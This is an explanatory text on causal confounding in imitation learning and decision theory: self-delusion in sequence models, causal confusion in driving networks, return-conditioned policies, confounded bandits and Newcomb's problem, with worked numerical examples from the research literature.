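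The records had passed the four checks almost perfectly. The estimated probabilities of targeting were all between 82% and 100%, and users with higher probabilities had larger estimated effects and were predicted to visit more often without adverts. One feature contradicted this pattern slightly. The study is therefore a good example of favourable conditions, but a single success can't show how reliable the checks are in less favourable ones.

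The harm from confounding also depends on how many people have effects close to the threshold. Suppose confounding adds 0.02 to every estimated effect, and a firm treats everyone whose estimate is above zero. If the true effects are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, the firm wrongly treats 2% of people and loses 0.16% of the benefit that the best rule would bring. If they are spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05, it wrongly treats 20% of people and loses 16% of the benefit. Effects this small are common in advertising, so even a slight bias can matter there.

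## Imitating an expert who knows more

A rule fitted to patients' outcomes in the hospital's records gave the wrong answer, so a designer could instead train a rule to copy what the doctors did. If the rule has no data on severity, it can only match the doctors' overall treatment rate and treat half of all patients, whatever their condition. Slightly fewer patients then recover than under the doctors, as in the randomised trial. Copying can't avoid this loss, because the learner has less information than the people it copies. A worse error is possible if the learner then interprets its own choices as if somebody well informed had made them.

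### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) isolates this error in a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box opened and its contents but not what the expert knew.

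The model is a perfect forecast of the expert's games. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now let the model play. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, in the proportions it learned. It then predicts what is inside in the same way as before. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box opened:

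$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid a)\,P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a) = 1$$

Whichever box it picked, the model is now certain of a prize. The correct probability is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a) = \frac{1}{2}$$

As in the hospital, the formulas differ only in the weights on the confounder, which here is the location of the prize. In the records, that location determined the expert's choice, so the choice was excellent evidence of where the prize was. A random pick doesn't depend on the location, so it provides no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating it as evidence a *self-delusion*.

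With only two boxes to choose from, the false certainty costs nothing, since both are equally good. It becomes expensive when there is an alternative. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog −1, and the player can decline to open a box and receive 0.5. An agent that values opening a box by the first formula expects 1 and opens one, although the true expected value is 0. (Whether a rational agent should ever treat its own choice as evidence is the subject of the next section.)

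### How the error compounds

When the agent acts repeatedly, each choice becomes part of the evidence for the next. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model has learned how such experts play, and now plays without being told which machine is best.

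If it treats its own picks like the expert's, picking a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies them by 3 and a failure divides them by 3. The combined effect of one round is:

| Result of the pick | Own pick treated as evidence | Own pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| No payout | odds × 2 | odds ÷ 3 |

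In the middle column, even a failed pick doubles the odds that the machine is the best. Each machine starts with a 20% chance of being the best. After five picks of the same machine with no payout, the model gives that machine an 89% chance, but the correct figure is 0.1%. Because the model picks machines in proportion to how often an expert would, the higher probability also makes it more likely to pick the same machine again.

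In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that treated its picks as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two, while the model that treated them as interventions ended up picking mostly the best machine in all three. Three runs are too few to prove much, but the odds explain the pattern.

The same thing can happen to a language model, whose actions are words. People who write about what is on a menu have usually read it, so in the training text the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" is good evidence about the menu. If a model produces this sentence by chance and then continues as if an informed person had written the sentence, it will keep offering cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues add that training a new model on such output would only confirm the error. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own text,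 and this should weaken the effect.

### Training on one's own actions

The remedy is to update on the results of an action without counting the choice of action as evidence. After action $a$ and observation $o$, an agent that conditions on its own action uses

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

and an agent that treats the action as an intervention drops the middle factor:

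$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the agent then picks actions as an expert would, averaged over this second distribution, it is using a form of Thompson sampling. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

A network that only maps histories to actions has no factor to drop, so the correction has to come from its training. Ortega and colleagues propose this procedure:

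1. Draw a task, and tell the expert the hidden fact but not the network.
2. Let the network predict the expert's next action, then draw its own action from that prediction.
3. Have the expert reveal what they would have done, and penalise the network by how little probability it gave to that action.
4. Discard the expert's action and continue the task from the network's own.

They call the third step *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action never takes place. In the box game, suppose the network opens box 1. The expert would have opened box 1 in half of these games and box 2 in the other half. The network therefore learns that its own choice of box 1 is not evidence of where the prize is.

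This needs an expert who is available during training and knows the hidden fact. Recorded games can't replace such an expert. If the network opens box 1 but the expert in the recorded game opened box 2, the record doesn't contain what happens next. Switching to a game in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 in every such game. Even a complete record of every possible game would have this problem. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning an adaptive policy from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem, and argued that it requires assumptions about the confounder.

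### When the observations reveal what the expert knew

No remedy is necessary if the learner can see everything the expert acted on. If a label marks the box that holds the prize, the choice of box adds no information about where the prize is, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction.

The learner overestimates its chances less when it has a more reliable hint. Suppose a note names the right box with probability $h$. The expert ignores the note, but in the records it opens the named box in a fraction $h$ of games. The learner opens the named box at the same rate and predicts a prize with certainty. It finds one with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$, so it overestimates its chances by $2h(1-h)$ on average. That is 0.5 when the note is worthless ($h = 0.5$), 0.18 when it is right 90% of the time and 0.02 when it is right 99% of the time.

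Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be close to this favourable case, because a long prompt or a detailed camera image often identifies the task. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more.

### The brake light

A learner can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light coincides almost perfectly with braking in the training data, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives well.

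They call this *causal misidentification*, and others call it causal confusion. The input contains everything the expert needed, but the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, and that correlation no longer holds once the learner is driving.

Their most realistic numbers come from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path.

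| Measure (lower is better) | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's actions more accurately but drove worse. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, but de Haan and colleagues cite other driving studies in which adding history also hurt performance. The prediction error was measured on driving that neither network had trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

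Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many of these cases to one shortcut, repeating the expert's previous action. If a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, and the record has 100 moments, a rule that repeats the last action is right at 99 of them, but a car that follows the rule never moves. Wen and colleagues tested six simulated robots whose networks saw the two latest observations, from which the previous action is easy to recover. In all six tasks, the robot's next action was easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's was from the expert's past actions, and some copies of one robot, a simulated cheetah, never started to run.

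The remedies are methods for finding out which inputs the expert used. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of trial runs. Asking an expert about the situations where different subsets led to different actions also worked on those tasks, but not on Atari games. In all of these tests, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, and it indicated the previous action.

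Other methods need less access. Wen and colleagues use only recorded demonstrations, and penalise the network for keeping information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the task's starting state and use the results to decide which features to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a feature that influences the expert.

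Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a standard imitation network to control a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had to pass a red cube from one gripper to the other, with six irrelevant cubes on the table. When they removed the irrelevant cubes, the network's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. A version that searched for the relevant image features, much as de Haan and colleagues had done, fell only from 96% to 82%. A randomly chosen set of features gave 48%, so the search accounted for much, but not all, of the gain.

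This seems unlikely to be the brake-light problem, though. The extra cubes had the same colours and positions throughout training, so unlike the light, they could not help predict the expert's actions. The network may have failed because the scene looked unfamiliar. Ordinary training with a varying number of extra cubes supports this explanation, since it reached 91%, although it needed more demonstrations.

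### Asking which actions preceded high returns

Some methods learn from records of mixed quality. The Decision Transformer (2021), for example, learns to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the total reward, or *return*, that followed. The user then enters a high return as the target and takes the action the model predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this fails when luck affects the return.

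Their example has three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. A moderate gamble gives 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that its average reward is −2.5. A second gamble never gives exactly 1. The records come from someone who picked among the three at random.

Take 300 records, 100 for each action. A return of 1 followed the safe action 100 times and the moderate gamble 50 times. The model therefore learns that when the return is 1, the action is safe with probability 2/3 and a gamble with probability 1/3. Asked for a return of 1, it chooses in those proportions and earns on average

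$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although it could have had 1 every time. More records would only make the proportions more exact. The result also depends on habits that should be irrelevant. If the person who made the records had picked the moderate gamble nine times as often as the safe action, the model would gamble 82% of the time and average −1.86.

The actions were random, so no hidden cause has biased these records, and averaging the returns for each action gives the correct values of 1 and −2.5. The model goes wrong because it uses the probability of the action given the return, when the decision depends on the distribution of returns given the action. Selecting the records with a good return removes all the gambles that failed. For the same reason, most of the actions that preceded winning a million are purchases of lottery tickets.

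Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method reliably reaches a target if and only if knowing that the target was reached gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. This condition holds for any target in a deterministic environment, where repeating the actions repeats the result. Many standard tests are deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem.

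Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next. It replaces each record's return with the average for its group, then trains as before. In the example, each action can form its own group. Every record of the moderate gamble then counts as −2.5, including the lucky ones, and a request for 1 always produces the safe action.

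In their tests on the gamble, the return-conditioned model averaged −0.02 at its best target, while ESPER and a method that estimates the value of each action both averaged 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned model scored 0.57 out of a possible 1, ESPER 0.81 and the value-estimating method 0.70. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned model. But ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, and may fail where that is difficult.

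### Choosing inputs from a causal diagram

Someone who knows which variables influence which can sometimes work out in advance whether copying the expert is safe. Kumor and colleagues gave a general test for this in 2021, the *sequential π-backdoor criterion*, which extends the logic of adjusting for recorded confounders to a series of copied actions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) restates the criterion and builds on it.

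The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For each action, the test removes the arrows that lead out of it and has later actions follow the learned rule. The proposed inputs pass if, once their values are fixed, the action is not associated with the final outcome. An action that can't affect the outcome passes automatically. The box game fails because the choice of box is still associated with the prize's location, and the learner has no input that accounts for this. It passes if the inputs include a label on the correct box.

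More inputs are not always better. In an example from Tagor and colleagues, a four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass, and the wind disturbs its reading. Direction and wind may be unrelated in general, but they are related among cases with the same compass reading, because any mismatch between the reading and the robot's direction must be due to the wind. The wind also affects whether the robot reaches the goal. Using the compass therefore creates a connection between the expert's actions and the outcome that does not come from the effects of those actions.

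Tagor and colleagues compared methods that drop the disturbed sensor with methods that use every input. The table gives each method's success rate when the wind or ground tremors in deployment differed from those in training. SQIL and IQ-Learn estimate the long-run value of behaving like the expert, while cloning only predicts the expert's next action.

| Task | Expert | SQIL, sensor dropped | IQ-Learn, sensor dropped | Cloning, sensor dropped | Cloning, all inputs |
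|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

SQIL and IQ-Learn also failed on both four-legged tasks when they used all the inputs. But with the same wind as in training, the two kinds of method scored about equally well and the extra sensor sometimes helped, so tests under those conditions would not have revealed the problem.

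The researchers supplied the causal diagram, so the experiment shows the value of knowing which sensor to drop, but not how a designer would find out. They also assume that hidden influences last only a few steps and that the causal structure stays the same throughout. Even then, the method only approximates the expert, because the learner never sees the robot's direction and the conditions for exact imitation therefore don't hold.

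### Other routes to hidden information

If the hidden fact stays the same for a whole episode, interactive training can help the learner discover it. Suppose the prize is in one of two boxes and stays there for ten rounds. The expert finds it ten times. A learner that treats its actions as interventions finds it 9.5 times on average, because the first box it opens reveals the answer. With only one round, its training still prevents false certainty, but the learner can do no better than chance.

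In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) work only from recorded demonstrations. They distinguish between information that the expert saw but the records omit, and noise that nobody saw. In their example, airline staff set profit margins knowing the seasonal demand, and fluctuating operating costs then change the final prices. A learner should infer the season from past prices but should not copy the noise from operating costs.

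Their method uses old history as an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the learner's inputs but not to the noise. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and suppose noise from $k$ or more steps ago is unrelated to the noise now. Then the right policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$E[\,a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\,] = 0$$

The policy's errors must be unpredictable from the old history. One model simulates the recent history from the old history, and a second learns to predict the expert's action from the simulated history, which does not contain the actual recent noise.

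With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, this method earned more reward than the other imitation methods on the ticket problem and three simulated robots. Ordinary cloning did little better than random actions on tickets. The method's advantage on tickets almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because it is hard to infer the present season from history that old. The method also requires that the noise be additive in the expert's action and that $k$, or an upper limit on it, be known. Shao and colleagues warn that noise in healthcare is often not additive.

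They prove that over $T$ steps the learner's shortfall is at most

$$T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the training error, $\nu$ is larger for a weaker instrument, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the history reveals what the expert saw. Better training reduces only the first term. $\delta$ is measured on the expert's own records, where past actions reveal some of what the expert knew. The learner's past actions don't contain that information, so the guarantee is most useful when the observations are informative by themselves.

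### Copying what the expert would usually do

In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) consider a learner with a noisy measurement of what the expert knew. Suppose doctors step up treatment exactly when a patient's lactate, a sign of poor circulation, is high. The records contain blood pressure and an unreliable lactate reading. Bo and Ghassami ask what the doctors would most often do if everyone had a given blood pressure but lactate levels across the population stayed the same.

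The calculation can be surprisingly simple. Take patients whose blood pressure is low now, and divide them by their pressure an hour ago:

| Patients | High lactate reading | Treatment stepped up |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure now and an hour ago | 74% | 90% |
| Low pressure now, normal an hour ago | 62% | 70% |
| All patients, if their pressure were low | 38% | 30% (calculated) |

Between the first two rows, the treatment rate rises by 20 percentage points as the share of high readings rises by 12. If 38% of all patients have a high reading, extending the same line gives a treatment rate of 30%. The learner doesn't need to know how accurate the readings are. This works if, given the true lactate level, the reading's errors are unrelated to blood pressure, and if the earlier pressure affects the doctors' decisions only through the current pressure and the lactate level. The reading must also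 be informative enough to distinguish the possible lactate levels.

Since 30% is less than half, the resulting rule doesn't step up treatment for patients with low blood pressure. The rule stays the same if another hospital's lactate readings have different errors. In simulations, and in a test that combined real intensive-care data with simulated doctors' decisions, Bo and Ghassami found their method more stable than cloning under such changes.

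But the rule gains this stability by discarding useful information. If the two groups in the table are equally large, the doctors step up treatment for 80% of patients with low pressure, because low pressure is itself a sign of high lactate. The calculation deliberately ignores that sign by treating blood pressure as if somebody had set it from outside, whereas a learner in a hospital only observes it. If the link with lactate is the same there, ordinary cloning agrees with the doctors on 80% of these patients and the "causal" rule on only 20%. Ortega and colleagues treat only the agent's own actions as interventions and use observations as evidence. This is the better starting point unless there is reason to expect the link to change.

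### Learning to experiment from records

An agent can still learn how to discover causes without acting during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate records of experts who first experimented and then used what they had found. When the agents could act for themselves, they also experimented, and they discovered and used causal links absent from the training data. Language models trained only to predict text did something similar when given a few examples of experiments with explanations.

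The box game shows why this is compatible with the problem of self-delusion. Suppose the prize stays in place for two rounds and the people in the records don't know where it is. They open a box at random, then open whichever box must hold the prize. Half of those who open box 1 first find the prize, so a model of these records correctly predicts a prize with probability 1/2 after its own first choice. The people's first choice was random and their second depended only on a result that the learner can also see, so the model learns a strategy that works wherever the prize is.

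Laskin and colleagues also used records of this kind to train the transformers that succeeded on unfamiliar bandit problems. The records showed a learning algorithm improving from its first attempts onwards.

The benefit depends on who made the records. If half of them came from people who already knew where the prize was, the model would predict a prize with probability 0.75 after its first choice, although the true chance is 0.5. It would still choose correctly in the second round, because enough records show what to do after finding a frog. If all the people knew, none would find a frog, and the records would contain no example of how to recover from a mistake.

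## The agent's own choice as evidence

In the game with the prize and the frog, a model became falsely certain because it treated its own random pick as evidence of where the prize was. Sometimes, though, an agent's choice really is evidence of something it can't influence. Philosophers have argued for over fifty years about whether a rational agent should then take that evidence into account. The training data and the way the designer scores a learned rule can make it behave as if it had an answer, even though nobody programmed one in.

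### Two formulas and a gene

Evidential decision theory values an action by what it indicates about outcomes, and causal decision theory by what it brings about. Their formulas differ only in the probability they use:

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid a, x)\,u(a,s)$$

$$EU_{\text{causal}}(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid do(a), x)\,u(a,s)$$

(Causal theorists define their probability in several ways. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the probability that $s$ would be the case if the agent were to do $a$. In the examples below, $do(a)$ gives the same numbers.)

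The standard case in which they disagree is the *smoking lesion*. According to the textbook, when people learned in the 1950s that smokers get cancer more often, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. Suppose this were true and smoking itself were harmless. The textbook gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and assumes that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer.

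The evidential value of smoking is then 1 − 10 × 0.8 = −7, and the value of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2, so the evidential formula favours abstaining. The causal formula uses the same probability of cancer for both acts. If half of all people smoke, that probability is 0.5, which gives −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. The causal formula favours smoking by 1 whatever the probability is.

In health records without a column for the gene, the average utility would be −2 for people who abstain and −7 for those who don't, so a rule fitted to those records would recommend that everybody abstain. This is the evidential answer, and it relies on the same comparison that misled the designer in the hospital example.

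Most people side with the causal theory here. *Egan and Agents* discusses a milder case from the philosopher Huw Price, in which the state that precedes a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Coco, who loves chocolate and gets migraines, has no reason to give up chocolate. According to the article, any intelligent person without training in decision theory would agree.

### The tickle defence

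Evidential theorists reply that their theory, properly applied, also permits smoking. The reply is known as the *tickle defence* because it assumes that the gene produces something the agent can feel. It has three premises:

1. The gene makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. The agent notices whether the urge is there.
3. Among people with the same urge, smokers are no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers.

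If all three hold, an agent who has taken the urge into account learns nothing more about their cancer risk from choosing to smoke. The evidence $x$ now includes the urge, and the two formulas agree.

Suppose, consistent with the textbook's percentages, that half of all people carry the gene, and that all carriers and nobody else feel the urge. Of those with the urge, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. Carriers have an 87.5% chance of cancer and other people 12.5%. Smokers as a group then have an 80% chance, as before. But someone who feels the urge has an 87.5% chance whether or not they smoke, so smoking is worth −7.75 and abstaining −8.75. For someone without the urge, smoking is worth −0.25 and abstaining −1.25. The evidential formula now favours smoking in both cases. A learned rule with the urge among its inputs would also favour smoking, because the urge acts as a recorded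 confounder.

The gene might weaken self-control instead of producing an urge. If everyone felt the same urge, and 90% of carriers but only 30% of other people gave in to it, then learning that someone gave in would triple the odds that they have the gene. With the same cancer rates, smoking would be worth −5.9 and abstaining −2.2. A defender can answer that people notice weak self-control too, but the defence then works only if there is a noticeable sign for every way the gene could act.

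People also misread their own motives. Suppose a fifth of the carriers have the urge without noticing it, though it affects their behaviour as much as anyone's. Among people who notice no urge, those who smoke have a 61% chance of cancer and those who abstain 14%, so the evidential formula again favours abstaining. The defence still works for perfectly rational agents if they would know their own desires, but people with ordinary self-knowledge need advice too. A learned rule can't take account of an urge unless its designer provides a measurement of it.

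Another factor can make the last premise fail even if the gene acts only through an urge that everyone notices. Stress, for example, might make people with a given urge more likely to give in, and might also raise their risk of cancer by a separate route. Smoking would then be a sign of stress. With the utilities above, the evidential formula ranks not smoking higher whenever smoking is associated with an increase of more than 10 percentage points in the chance of cancer, whatever the source of the association.

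Where the defence succeeds, both theories lead to the same choice, so the defence removes an objection to the evidential theory but gives no reason to prefer it.

### Is a choice an intervention?

Glymour and Meek (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute is misplaced. They think it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event, such as smoking, and conditioning on an action that brings the event about.

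The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an experimenter who pays people to take a product that health-conscious people are otherwise more likely to take, so taking it is no longer a sign of concern for health. Glymour and Meek propose that everyone should use the conditional formula, and that agents who regard their own choice as an intervention should condition on that. A smoker who does so leaves the probability of the gene at 0.5 and gets the causal values, −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. A smoker who sees the choice as a product of the usual causes gets −7 and −2. The two then disagree about what kind of event a choice is, while sharing the same standard of rationality.

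Stern (2019) points out in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek don't say which view an agent should take of its own choices, and adds that an agent can reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening, a case their framework doesn't cover. Hitchcock develops their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* as a way to understand the causal theory. Some philosophers go further and hold that anyone deliberating should regard the available acts as evidentially independent of the past, a view Schwarz discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?*.

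Even a genuine intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Suppose smoking and a serious disease can each cause low birth weight. If she smokes, that is evidence against the disease, because smoking may explain the low weight, although it doesn't prevent the disease. This is true even if she decides by tossing a coin.

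If a learned rule uses only the recorded evidence and a random draw, its choices are interventions with respect to hidden causes, for the same reason that ignorability holds in a learner's own trials. But its choices can still be evidence of what people or machines have predicted about the rule.

### Playing against one's inclination

An agent can treat its final choice as an intervention and still learn something from what it was about to do. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show how much this can be worth in an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The machines detect both and adjust their payouts. The four situations are equally common:

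| Situation | Drawn to | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% or 20% of the time, an average of 15%. The law requires a win rate of 30%, which inspectors check by sending people to machines at random. Each machine then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, and the casino passes.

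Both machines pay out 15% of the time in the records and 30% in the trial, so neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer one machine. But the gamblers drawn to machine 1 are those in the first and last rows. They win 15% of the time on machine 1 and would win (50 + 40)/2 = 45% of the time on machine 2. For gamblers drawn to machine 2, the rates are swapped. A rule that takes the inclination as input and picks the *other* machine therefore wins 45% of the time. Knowing about the drink and the lights as well would not improve on this rule, because the other machine pays more in every row.

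The trial's 30% win rate is an average over two groups. The random draw sends half of the gamblers to the machine they wanted, where they win 15% of the time, and half to the other one, where they win 45%. Randomising removed the bias in the records, but the inspectors also discarded the gamblers' inclinations, which were the only available clue to the hidden variables. Someone with both the records and the trial data can recover $w$, the win rate on the machine gamblers didn't want, from 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × $w$. The inspectors could also measure $w$ by asking each gambler which machine they are about to play, and only then assigning one at random.

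Bareinboim and colleagues tested versions of Thompson sampling in simulations of 1,000 plays each. The standard version, which did not use the inclination, fell short of the best possible play by about 150 wins. A version with the inclination as an input fell short by 11. A third version also started with the gamblers' records of what following an inclination pays, and favoured the machine that looked better more strongly. It fell short by less than one win on average.

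In their other casino, machine 1 wins more often in the records (40% against 15%), but machine 2 wins more often in the trial (37.5% against 35%). Going against the inclination again wins 45% of the time.

Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, shows that the best rule of this kind is never worse than the best policy from an ordinary experiment, and can be better only if the inclination carries information about the reward. The information also has to change the decision. In the hospital example, a doctor's inclination to treat indicates that the patient's case is probably severe, but treatment is best for both severe and mild cases, so using the inclination doesn't improve the decision. Skalnes illustrates the set-up with a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is turning and can override the driver. This works only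 if the computer senses the turn correctly and the road doesn't change in the meantime. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat such rules as a general class and study the trade-off between better results and the agent's autonomy.

Both decision theories recommend switching machines once the gambler has noticed the inclination, which serves as the tickle. But the advice could stop working if many gamblers followed it, because the casino could then reprogram its machines to account for switching.

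### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented an extreme case of this in 1960. A transparent box contains £1,000, and a closed box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The night before, a very reliable predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

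*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out the values for an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. The evidential value of one-boxing is 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. On the causal theory, the boxes' contents are already fixed, so if the million is there with probability $m$, one-boxing is worth £1,000,000$m$ and two-boxing is worth £1,000 more.

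In one argument for two-boxing, a friend has seen inside the closed box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the closed one is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so the friend doesn't have to exist. The main argument for one-boxing is that almost everyone who took only the closed box got a million, and almost everyone who took both got a thousand.

Similarity between two people can make one's choice evidence of the other's, without any supernatural prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to confess. If both confess, they get 5 years each, and if both stay silent, they get 1 year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so the causal theory recommends it. But suppose the suspects think so much alike that each is 80% confident of making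 the same choice as the other. The expected sentence is then 4 years for a suspect who confesses and 2.4 years for one who stays silent, so the evidential theory recommends silence.

### Repeating what has worked

Suppose a learner faces Newcomb's problem many times and has no theory about it. It simply repeats whichever choice has earned more on average. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that this procedure leads to the evidential answer, and calls the proof trivial. If $N_a$ is the number of times the learner took action $a$, then with enough experience

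$$\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} u_i \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

The right-hand side is the evidential formula. After 100 rounds of each choice with a 95% accurate predictor, the learner would typically have averaged £950,000 from one-boxing and £51,000 from two-boxing, so it would go on to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that standard reinforcement learning algorithms, run on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, reached the solution that maximises conditional expected utility.

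The result depends on where the learner's experience came from. If it chose by tossing a coin after the predictor had filled the boxes, and the predictor couldn't foresee the toss, the closed box would be full equally often after either choice. If the box was full half of the time, the averages would approach £500,000 for one-boxing and £501,000 for two-boxing, so the same procedure would lead to two-boxing. The £1,000 difference would equal one standard error only after 500,000 rounds of each choice. In such data $P(s \mid a)$ equals $P(s \mid do(a))$, so the learner can't tell the two theories apart. If it then stops tossing coins and becomes predictable, the averages from its earlier rounds no longer apply.

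It also matters who calculates the reward. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, and finds that their behaviour sometimes fits their own decision theory and sometimes the overseer's. For instance, an overseer who sees the choice but never looks in the closed box has to score the choice by its expected value. One-boxing scores higher under the evidential formula and two-boxing under the causal one, so an agent trained on these scores will follow the overseer's theory.

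### Predictors that know the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider a predictor that knows the probabilities with which an agent acts but not the outcome of each random draw. They think this is more realistic for AI, since others may study a program's code or past behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that other drivers cut in front of because they know it is careful. If the car drove carefully only on randomly chosen days and nobody could tell which, the results from those days would make constant care look much better than it is.

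In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the other box 5. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent one-boxes, which is also the probability that the closed box is full:

| Policy | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box ($p = 1$) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Toss a coin ($p = 0.5$) | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
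| Always two-box ($p = 0$) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always one-boxing is the best policy, but in every row two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. Suppose a value-based learner such as Q-learning starts by one-boxing 95% of the time and two-boxing the other 5% to explore. It averages 9.5 from one-boxing and 14.5 from two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often and both averages fall, but two-boxing still averages 5 more. The learner ends up always two-boxing, for an average of 5.

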